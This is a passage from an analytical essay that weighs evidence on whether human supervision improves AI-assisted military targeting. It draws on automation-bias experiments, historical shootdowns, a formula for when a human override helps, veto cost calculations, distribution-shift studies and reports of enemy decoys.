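| Changed the decision about firing after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so across all rounds they would have been right about 63% of the time in the first experiment and 53% in the second. The robot alone would have been right half the time, no better than chance. Working with it made people less accurate, so these teams did not even achieve augmentation.

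The reversals were somewhat reasonable. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and it makes sense to defer to a partner who seems better. But the robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and nothing it did afterward justified such a high rating.

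Changing their answers this readily would have helped the undergraduates if the robot had been accurate. Their results imply that when the robot disagreed, they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. If they had responded the same way to a robot that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes independently of theirs, they would have been right about 86% of the time. That is better than the 72% they scored alone, but worse than the robot's 90%.

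As in the skin cancer research, more confident participants were somewhat less likely to change their answers. Undergraduates who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In both experiments, participants were also less willing to change a judgment from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. If officers share this reluctance, they may be somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice to strike than wrong advice to hold fire.

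Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, which limits what can be learned from it. The task tested memory, and participants had nothing left to check once the symbol had vanished. An officer who doubts a recommendation may be able to look at the video again or ask for another source. The experiments are most relevant to an officer who has no time to do either.

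People may be more wary when a machine advises them on right and wrong. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical military decisions, several participants questioned whether a robot adviser had any moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these were stated opinions, and what baggage screeners and students in flight simulators said about their aids poorly predicted how much they relied on those aids.

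### Experience with AI in nine countries

Militaries often propose training as the remedy for over-reliance on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice that was said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

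People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after receiving the AI's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

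However, the survey measured how often people switched their answers, not how often switching was a mistake. The advice was right half the time, so many who switched were correcting an error. Respondents also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. The drop at the top of the scale depends on a small group, because about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.32 on a 0-to-1 index. The survey is decent evidence that experience changes how people use AI advice, but weaker evidence that it improves their decisions.

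### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets who completed the survey received a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in a course.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets were less likely to be misled. After statistical adjustment, they switched to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the rounds in which it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. (The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which are apparently shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.)

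This is encouraging for supervision, because the cadets will become officers. They answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, but the difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores and AI background. Military training could explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other possible explanations are the way West Point selects its students and the fact that fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

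The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that under-reliance was far more common than automation bias. The counts make that conclusion doubtful. Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which would be most of those rounds. But cadets who got 77% of practice questions right would already have agreed with most of the correct advice. Many of the 229 were therefore probably rounds in which a cadet started with the right answer and kept it.

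Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when they read that it was still being tested. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, yet Kahn and colleagues present the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The result shows that future officers pay attention to what they are told about testing, which is useful if the testing was sound but otherwise dangerous.

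The cadets switched their answers less often than participants in the simulated drone strikes, who changed most of the answers that the robot disputed. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The cadets switched in 14% of all rounds with advice, and the young civilians in 23%, but those totals include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Counted the same way, participants in the drone experiments switched about 30% and 35% of the time. The rest of the gap may reflect the tasks, since the cadets and civilians could compare the aircraft's features with a guide, while participants in the drone task had only a fading memory to rely on.

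### The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

In war, crews have made fatal mistakes both by rejecting a machine's output and by following it. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, their term for under-reliance.

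By that account, the crew would have done better to trust the system. This is some of the strongest wartime evidence against assuming that a person makes a weapon safer. But Aegis was informing people who decided whether to fire, and we can't infer from one correct identification how often it would have fired wrongly if it had controlled the missiles alone.

The crew also expected an attack, and expectation alone can affect judgment. In an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When warned of a general threat, they were not significantly better at recognizing enemies, but they were slightly more likely to mistake friendly or neutral figures for enemies. That increase was only marginally significant, and the reservists were in far less danger than a ship's crew in combat.

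During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and the system that identifies friendly aircraft. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and continued because established practice favored the automated settings.

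People were present in both incidents but did not stop the machine's error from leading to a strike. An unsupervised Patriot battery with the same fault would presumably have fired too, so the shootdowns are evidence that supervision failed, but not that it should be removed. They also show that automation bias can result from policy. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote the procedures are at fault, not the operator who follows them.

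Calculating an error rate from these shootdowns would require knowing how many aircraft the crews and their systems correctly left alone, and how often each corrected the other. As with airline pilots, people pay much less attention to the successes than to the disasters.

### Speed and accuracy in recent wars

The best-known figures for AI targeting concern speed and labor. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. With 20 people, the unit performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Since 2,000 is 100 times 20, the factor may refer to staff rather than time.

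Either way, the comparison is between people with Maven and people without it, so it is evidence of augmentation. It does not show how often Maven's suggestions were wrong or how many errors the 20 people caught.

The United States used the system on a much larger scale in its 2026 war against Iran. Citing a Bloomberg report from March, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command relied on it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that such systems helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. The number of targets attacked measures output, and it could rise because the software found real targets faster, because officers spent less time checking each one, or both.

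Ukraine also uses software such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and generate recommendations. The most disputed case is Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues describe them as tools that recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports alleged that officers had only seconds to review a person Lavender had selected. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

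Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, judge that the early reports were probably wrong about how Lavender was used. They think its use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept before a strike. If so, much of the human responsibility would shift from the officer who reviews each name to the commander who sets the confidence threshold. A lower threshold produces more targets from the same software, and a larger share of them will be mistakes. The dispute is about how people used the system, and neither the allegation nor the rebuttal measures its accuracy.

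Measuring accuracy would also require reliable records of who was killed. Holbrook and colleagues warn against recording everyone killed in a strike as a combatant by default. This hides false alarms, much as fraud records hide legitimate payments that were blocked by mistake. If a comparison of supervised and autonomous systems relied on such records, it could be wrong in either direction.

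## When a team beats AI alone: the cases compared

People improved on the machine's decisions in some of the preceding cases and made them worse in others. The outcome depends on how often people correct the machine's errors and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones.

### The condition for a useful override

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A person reviews its answers, corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is then:

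*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

The team therefore beats the AI only if:

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

| AI accuracy | *c*/*s* must exceed | Correct answers a person can afford to spoil, if they catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

A better AI is harder for a team to beat because it leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. It may also lower *c*, since the cases it still gets wrong may be hard for people too.

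A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still meet the condition, because it does not include the person's own accuracy. Suppose an officer working alone classifies 70 of 100 buildings correctly and the AI classifies 90 correctly. If the officer replaced every AI answer with their own, the team would get 70 right. But if the officer overruled the AI only on buildings they had visited, correcting three of its errors and making one right answer wrong, the team would get 92 right.

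*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports the counts needed to calculate both rates for seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | *c* | *s* | *c*/*s* | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
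| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The teams beat the AI only in the last three studies, where the doctors were already at least slightly better than it. Campagner and colleagues call the other four a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. But in those four studies, the doctors seem to have lost to the AI mainly because they relied on it too little. Doctors who were wrong at first rejected a correct AI 59% to 84% of the time, while those who were right at first gave in to a wrong AI only 9%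 to 15% of the time. All four studies used a simulated AI, which may have affected how much doctors trusted it.

Campagner and colleagues also prove a simpler version of the condition. It assumes a yes-or-no decision, an AI that is more accurate than the person, and a team that keeps any answer they agree on. The team then beats the AI if and only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team adopts the person's answer. An organization could check this from its records if it later learns the right answers.

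### Applying the condition to a veto

A person with a veto can change only the cases the AI has flagged, so the relevant *a* is the share of flags that are right.

In the phishing trial, four of the AI's five flags were right, so *c*/*s* had to exceed 4. The analysts' ratio was 3.8, and the team made about as many errors as the AI alone. In the Stockholm screening study, about 8% of the women the AI flagged had cancer, so the ratio had to exceed only about 0.08. Even dismissing every flag would have reduced total errors. When targets are rare, a veto can easily improve accuracy and still do harm, because a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm.

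An example from Amin and colleagues shows what a good second check can add. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken on its own, is right about 6.5% of the time. If both flag the same person, they are right 83% of the time. But they both flag only 49% of the people who have the disease. The calculation assumes that the two make their errors independently.

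### Different errors

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved when making different errors is enough for a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. They divide cases into types and assume that the team's error on each type depends only on how large the person's and the AI's errors are on that type, and that it falls somewhere between the two. Under these assumptions, the team cannot beat both members if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the team gives the person's answer the same weight on every type.

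In their example, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease, and half of the patients are of each type. The doctors' average error is 0.75 grades and the AI's is 0.50. The team gives the doctor's answer a weight of 25% on type 1 and 75% on type 2:

| | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | AI's error (type 1, type 2) | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder contrast | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.53 |
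| Sharper contrast | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.45 |

The team relies on the right member in both rows, but it beats the AI only when their strengths differ sharply. If *H* is the person's average error, *A* the AI's smaller average error and *w* the weight on the person, the exact condition is:

(*H* − *A*) × average of *w* < covariance of *w* with (*d*ₐ − *d*ₕ)

Here *d*ₐ is how far the AI's errors on a type exceed its own average, and *d*ₕ is the same measure for the person. The covariance is large when the team gives the person more weight on the types where the AI is unusually weak. The left side is 0.125 in both rows, and the right side is 0.100 in the first row and 0.175 in the second.

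In the second row, the team's error on type 2 is 0.46, worse than the doctor's 0.35. Donahue and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, every team that beats both its members on average must do worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. So a targeting team with a lower average error could still be more dangerous than unaided soldiers in, say, crowded markets.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much human and machine errors differ. They had 145 people and several neural networks classify noisy images, then combined their answers with a statistical model. The correlation between a person's and a network's underlying scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. A person and a network together could therefore beat two people or two networks, but only if their accuracies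 were fairly close. The model assumes that the scores follow normal distributions, and it learns from images with known answers. Because the model combined the answers, the result shows how much useful information people have, but not whether they would use it well when overruling a machine.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace the different errors that people and AI make to two sources, different information and different abilities. Their framework assumes that the person and the AI can each decide alone and that someone can later measure the errors of both. They tested each source in an experiment.

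In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, then adjusted an AI's estimate. Some also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. The average errors were:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| Photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

Only the team with photographs was significantly better than the AI. This is direct evidence that contextual information can help people improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. The team reduced the AI's error by $15,000, but choosing the better of the human and AI estimates for every house would have reduced it by about $62,000.

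In the second experiment, 144 people classified images with one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on 27% of the 15 images used, but the researchers had trained one to do well on images that people find hard. Teams with that AI made errors on 15% of images, compared with 25% for teams with the ordinary one. The gain would probably be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers picked the images so that the AIs would be equally accurate and make different errors. On the full test set, the specially trained AI was less accurate than the ordinary one (34% errors against 27%), so a buyer who compared only the AIs' own scores would have chosen the one that gave worse team results.

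### Knowing whom to trust

A human and an AI that make different errors can benefit from working together only if someone can tell which answer is wrong. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no decisions in which the human and the AI each state a probability, and a fixed rule combines the two without data on how their judgments relate. It assumes that both are well calibrated, so that what they call 80% likely is true 80% of the time. The paper proves that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

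This is because calibration describes a person's record over all cases, while overrides happen only when that person and the AI disagree. Suppose an officer is 95% sure in each of 100 cases and is right in 95. The AI disagrees with the officer in six of them. If all five of the officer's errors are among those six, the officer is right in only one of the disagreements, despite being perfectly calibrated.

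The theorem allows one exception. A member who is completely certain, and whose certainty is always justified, can safely overrule the other. An officer might, for example, veto a strike on a building they can see is a working hospital, but not veto one because of a general suspicion. The theorem shows that good individual calibration cannot guarantee a team's success without data on who tends to be right when the members disagree. It concerns the worst possible case, so it does not show that teams usually fail.

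Even with such data, the cases that need a person can be hard to find. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of questions, and on another 8.9% it was wrong but people were right. A perfect system for choosing between them would have scored about 78%. Software that chose by confidence scored 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

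The task is harder still if nobody knows how good the AI is, which could happen when an army moves to a new region. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person in that position can be sure of gaining from an AI's predictions. In their main model, errors are normally distributed and the only unknown is how closely the AI's output tracks the truth. A gain over the person alone is much easier to guarantee if the person and the AI tend to err in opposite directions. On forecasting and social science questions, they found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction.

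### The cases side by side

The table begins with cases in which teams beat the AI and ends with those that have no direct test of whether teams beat the AI. "Both" means researchers had scores for the person alone and the AI alone. A dash means the information is missing or unclear.

| Case | Team compared with | Better alone | Arrangement | Prevalence | Outcome feedback | Contextual information | Result for the team |
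|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with GPT-4o | Both | AI | Advice, in conversation | n/a | — | None | Above both |
| House prices with photographs | Both | AI | Advice | n/a | — | Photograph | Above both |
| Baggage, ordinary bombs | AI | — | Advice | 24%, all threats | — | None | Above AI |
| Simulated drone strikes | Both | Person | Advice | — | None | None | Above AI, below person |
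| Skin images | Both | AI | Advice | Seven equal groups | — | None | Level with AI |
| Flight simulator | Both | AI | Advice | n/a | — | Accurate gauges | Level with AI |
| Phishing emails | Both | AI | Triage and veto | 20% | — | — | Level with AI |
| Phishing emails | Both | AI | Advice | 20% | — | — | Below AI |
| Test set of mammograms | Both | AI | Advice | 50% | — | None | Slightly below AI |
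| Written patient cases, GPT-4 | Both | AI | Advice | n/a | — | None | Below AI |
| Baggage, bombs in electronics | Both | AI | Advice | Raised for the test | — | None | Far below AI |
| Laboratory experiments | Both | AI in two-thirds | Mostly advice | Varied | Rare | Rare | Below AI where it was stronger |
| Camouflaged soldiers | Both | Depends on aid | Advice | — | — | None | Above weak aids, below the best |
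| Chest X-rays | Both | Depends on standard | Advice | Varied | — | Patient history, for some | No better than person |
| Routine breast screening | Person | — | Triage and advice | Under 1% | Late and partial | Earlier images | Above person |
| Card payments | Person | — | Advice | 15% | Missed frauds only | — | More accurate than person |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Person | — | AI takes control | Very rare | — | Pilot's intentions | Above person |

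### Which differences matter

Vaccaro and colleagues found the clearest pattern, which is that teams usually beat the AI when the person alone was better than the AI and lost to it when the AI was better. Part of this is trivial, because a stronger person can beat a weak AI by ignoring it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the reverse point about augmentation, that a person with a stronger AI can improve on their own performance just by always following it. The informative cases are therefore those in which the AI was stronger than the person and the team still beat it.

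In several of these cases, people questioned GPT-4o, adjusted a price estimate, or gave a separate diagnosis that a formula combined with the AI's, rather than accepting or rejecting a finished answer. The physical therapists in the earlier meta-analysis corrected the AI's inputs. A small adjustment can improve a price estimate even if the person is only roughly right, but an officer cannot partly approve a strike.

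The two baggage experiments are the closest comparison, because both used working screeners and equally sensitive detectors. Screeners did better than the detector when the bombs were ordinary, but much worse when the bombs were inside electronics, where the detector's alarms were also less often correct. This fits the override condition, since people who cannot recognize a bomb will miss the AI's errors and dismiss its correct alarms.

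Contextual information helps when people use it, as they did with the house photographs and earlier mammograms. But the students in the flight simulator followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite having accurate gauges, and patient histories made the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment only slightly more accurate.

The phishing trial is the best evidence that the arrangement matters, because the AI and the emails were the same in both rows. Triage kept analysts from wrongly flagging harmless emails that the AI had cleared, but the team still only matched the AI.

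Prevalence and feedback are harder to judge. Prevalence differed greatly between routine mammograms and the test set, but the radiologists reading the test set also had no earlier images. Few of the cases give clear information about feedback, and none in the table varied it deliberately.

Two cases fit poorly with any simple rule. People who worked with GPT-4o had no special information and were much less accurate than the AI, yet together they did better than either did alone. In the simulated drone strikes, the team beat the AI but did worse than the person would have done alone. Beating a poor AI is therefore not enough to justify using a team.

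### Where the AI-alone figure is missing

The cases without a direct test of AI alone are mostly the ones closest to real use, including routine breast screening, the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, the F-16 and the Maven targeting system. Hospitals and air forces had good reason not to let the machine decide everything, so most of the direct evidence against teams comes from experiments in which people had little contextual information and nothing serious at stake.

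That gap could hide synergy in real work, as it may have in MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, but it could equally hide losses. Running the AI silently on the same cases would show which is happening, but only where someone later learns the right answer. Screening programs usually learn it within a few years, whereas after a military strike the evidence may be buried under a collapsed building.

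## What the evidence implies for supervised and autonomous targeting

Evidence from other fields supports the claim that supervised AI outperforms unaided soldiers much more strongly than the claim that it outperforms autonomous weapons. But applying this evidence to war requires further assumptions in both cases, some of which are weak.

### Supervised AI compared with soldiers alone

Anyone who argues from hospitals and airports that officers would target better with AI is assuming three things:

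- People who use AI usually make better decisions than people who don't.
- AI recognizes targets in war well enough to be useful.
- Officers rely on AI at least as sensibly as the people in the studies did.

People usually gain from AI, as they did in most laboratory experiments and in the Swedish screening trial. But radiologists reading chest X-rays gained nothing on average, and the robot in the simulated drone strikes made participants less accurate. The benefit therefore depends on how well the AI recognizes targets in the places where armies use it, and recent tests give reason to doubt that it recognizes them well. There is little evidence about officers, although West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did.

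Even if all three assumptions hold, they cover only the quality of each decision, and AI also changes how many decisions an army makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit carries out 100 strikes without AI, 10 of them wrongful, and 1,000 with AI, 50 of them wrongful. AI has halved the unit's error rate, but the unit makes five times as many wrongful strikes. Whether that is better depends on what the other 950 strikes achieve. Breast screening does not have this problem, because reading mammograms faster does not increase the number of women due for screening.

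### Supervised AI compared with autonomous weapons

Human-AI teams do not beat AI alone as a general rule, so the same kind of argument does not work for the second comparison. When the AI was the stronger member, teams in the laboratory did worse than the AI on average.

A narrower argument, that officers can help when they have useful information the AI lacks, is more plausible. People with such information can improve on an AI that outperforms them, as happened when they could see photographs of the houses they were pricing. Officers may often have such information, but they would also have to use it to stop the right strikes, and no public figures show how often they do. Evidence about vetoes is scarce even outside war, and in the phishing trial, analysts who could only reject the AI's flags did no better than the AI alone.

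The case for autonomy has similar gaps. Its supporters can point to the many experiments in which people made a good AI worse. To apply those results to war, they must assume that AI is already better than officers at identifying targets, that it stays accurate outside its tests, and that officers, like the participants, know little beyond what is on the screen. Because most of the experiments simply counted mistakes, they must also assume that all errors are equally bad, which is plainly wrong in war.

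### When a veto is worth its cost

A person with a veto will stop some false engagements and some valid ones. If a wrongful strike is *w* times as bad as a missed target, the veto is worthwhile when:

*w* × false engagements stopped > valid engagements stopped

The numbers in this example are invented. A system observes 1,000 people, of whom 50 are lawful targets. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it proposes to engage 45 of them and misses 5. An overseer stops 60% of the false engagements and 15% of the valid ones, or 6.75 of the 45 on average. The number of false engagements depends on the system's specificity:

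| Specificity | False engagements proposed | False engagements stopped | Total errors without veto | Total errors with veto | Veto pays if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 28.5 | 52.5 | 30.8 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 11.8 |

At 95% specificity, the veto reduces total errors by about 40%. At 99.9%, it doubles them, and it is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is at least about twelve times as bad as a missed target. Many people would put that ratio far higher for killing a civilian, but others would answer that a missed fighter may go on to kill several people. The ratio also depends on the target, since missing a lookout matters less than missing a missile crew.

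The result also depends on other assumptions. If only 5 of the 1,000 people were lawful targets, the veto at 99.9% specificity would be worthwhile if *w* was above 1.1, because a larger share of the proposed strikes would be false. If half of the valid targets that the overseer stopped were still there after a second look, *w* would need to be only about 6. But at 99.9% specificity only about one in 48 proposed strikes would be false, and people tend to miss rare things. If the overseer caught 20% of the false proposals instead of 60%, *w* would have to be above 35.

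An army could also reduce wrongful strikes without an overseer by making the AI more cautious. At 95% specificity, the overseer lets through about 38 valid engagements and 19 false ones. Under the signal detection model from the baggage research, raising the AI's threshold enough to allow only 19 false engagements would leave about 40 valid ones, so this overseer is slightly worse than a stricter setting. To do better, the overseer would have to stop fewer than about 10% of valid engagements while still stopping 60% of the false ones.

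That calculation assumes the AI's scores for targets and non-targets follow bell curves. A stricter threshold would not help when the AI is confidently wrong, for instance because of outdated intelligence or enemy deception. The case for a human veto is therefore strongest where the person can notice things that the AI's confidence does not reflect.

### Unfamiliar scenes and vehicles

If specificity fell from 99.9% in testing to 99% in use, the required weight in the example would drop from about 12 to 1.2. Recent research suggests that distribution shift can reduce accuracy by much more than this.

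Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images from the two simple scenes used in training, but 22.8% in urban, factory and woodland scenes.

Accuracy fell partly because the network had learned the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, it still named 75.6% of them correctly in the training scenes, but only 6.9% in the new ones. Blanking out the background instead of the vehicles raised accuracy in the new scenes to only 30.8%, so most of the drop must have other causes. A second network, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better.

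Shaya also tested what happens when most vehicle types have training images from a particular angle but a few don't. Where the gap in viewing angle was largest, the network recognized the missing types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had images from that angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. If an army has many images of enemy vehicles and few of local farm trucks, its network could similarly mistake the trucks for enemy vehicles.

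Similar problems occur with thermal cameras. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a network on vehicles 1 to 2.5 kilometers away. It scored 99.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of finding and correctly naming vehicles at those distances, but 37.7 at 3 kilometers. At 3 kilometers, it scored 62.2 on a T-72 tank and 16.3 on a pickup truck.

The figures show that near-perfect test scores are weak evidence for letting a system operate autonomously in a new place. They are not estimates of how often a weapon would strike civilians, because these are research models and naming one of 40 vehicle types is harder than telling a tank from a truck. The figures support supervision only if officers do better on the same images, and neither study tested people. They also weaken the case that AI improves on soldiers alone, because an officer who learned to trust a system in one region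 may keep trusting it in another.

### Enemies who try to deceive

Enemies adapt to the AI systems they face, unlike cancers. In 2026, Russian forces began painting trucks with bold white stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. In RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, who directs the University of Texas laboratory, says the paint makes trucks look unlike the AI's training images. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly before developers retrain the AI and the Russians change the paint.

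*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) points out that the dazzle stripes on Russian trucks make them more conspicuous to people. This seems to favor human supervision, but a supervisor who can only veto the AI's targets cannot add a truck that the AI has overlooked, while someone watching the full video could. Newdick reports that the paint's effectiveness is still unknown, and *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (RNL, 2026) notes that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones.

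Decoys, by contrast, are meant to attract fire. UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) reports that Russian forces have set up soldier mannequins to distract drones with machine vision. A person might reject a strike on one of these mannequins. But decoys are also meant to fool people. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons placed in plain view of drone operators, near real equipment that was much better hidden.

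Radio deception can fool people too. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls pretending over the radio to be in a trench in Ukraine, which prompted Russian soldiers to come out and search it. Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys, but acknowledges that their effect on automated classifiers is still a hypothesis. Human supervision therefore helps against deception when the trick is obvious to a person who can act on it, but makes little difference when a decoy fools both the person and the classifier.

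### Shared mistakes and private knowledge

The overseer in the example catches 60% of false engagements, whatever their cause. But an officer watching the same video as the AI may make the same mistakes, such as taking a shovel for a rifle. If half of the AI's false engagements came from misleading images like this and the overseer caught none of them, the overseer would stop 30% of all false engagements instead of 60%. At 99.9% specificity, *w* would then have to be above 24 instead of 12.

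Agreement between sources can mislead even without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and machine gunners were watching the same terrain and probably expected the same enemy, so their reports were less independent than they seemed. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sources might have helped, but opposes letting it make the decision.

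In the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, people and software may have relied on the same bad information. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says that outdated data in the system was the likely cause and that the role of the Maven system is still in question. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, also listed old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as factors.

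An officer who checked the target against the same outdated records would have found nothing wrong, and an autonomous weapon using them would presumably have struck the school too. But according to a CNN investigation described in *CNN: Το φονικό «λάθος» στη Μινάμπ* (Σγούρδου, 2026), US personnel ignored warnings that information in the database was old. If so, some people knew enough to question the data, but the targeting process did not use what they knew.

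Private knowledge and judgment can also prevent disasters. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. This was an ideal situation for a human check, because real attacks were so rare that almost any alarm would be false, and acting on a false one could have started a nuclear war. However, one famous success does not show how reliably other officers would do the same.

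Keating cites a CNN report that in 2026 an American analyst used AI to produce an "entirely false" account of nuclear components on a Chinese ship. Someone also caught this mistake, but only when US forces were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. The report does not explain how the mistake was found, so it is unclear whether good supervision or luck was responsible.

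### Time to check

Some weapons have to respond faster than people can. *Warfare* (2026) gives the examples of the US Navy's Phalanx, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and Israel's Iron Dome. A person may be able to intervene in these systems, but cannot monitor and react nearly as fast. Time pressure favors autonomy here, particularly because the people the weapon protects could die if it waits.

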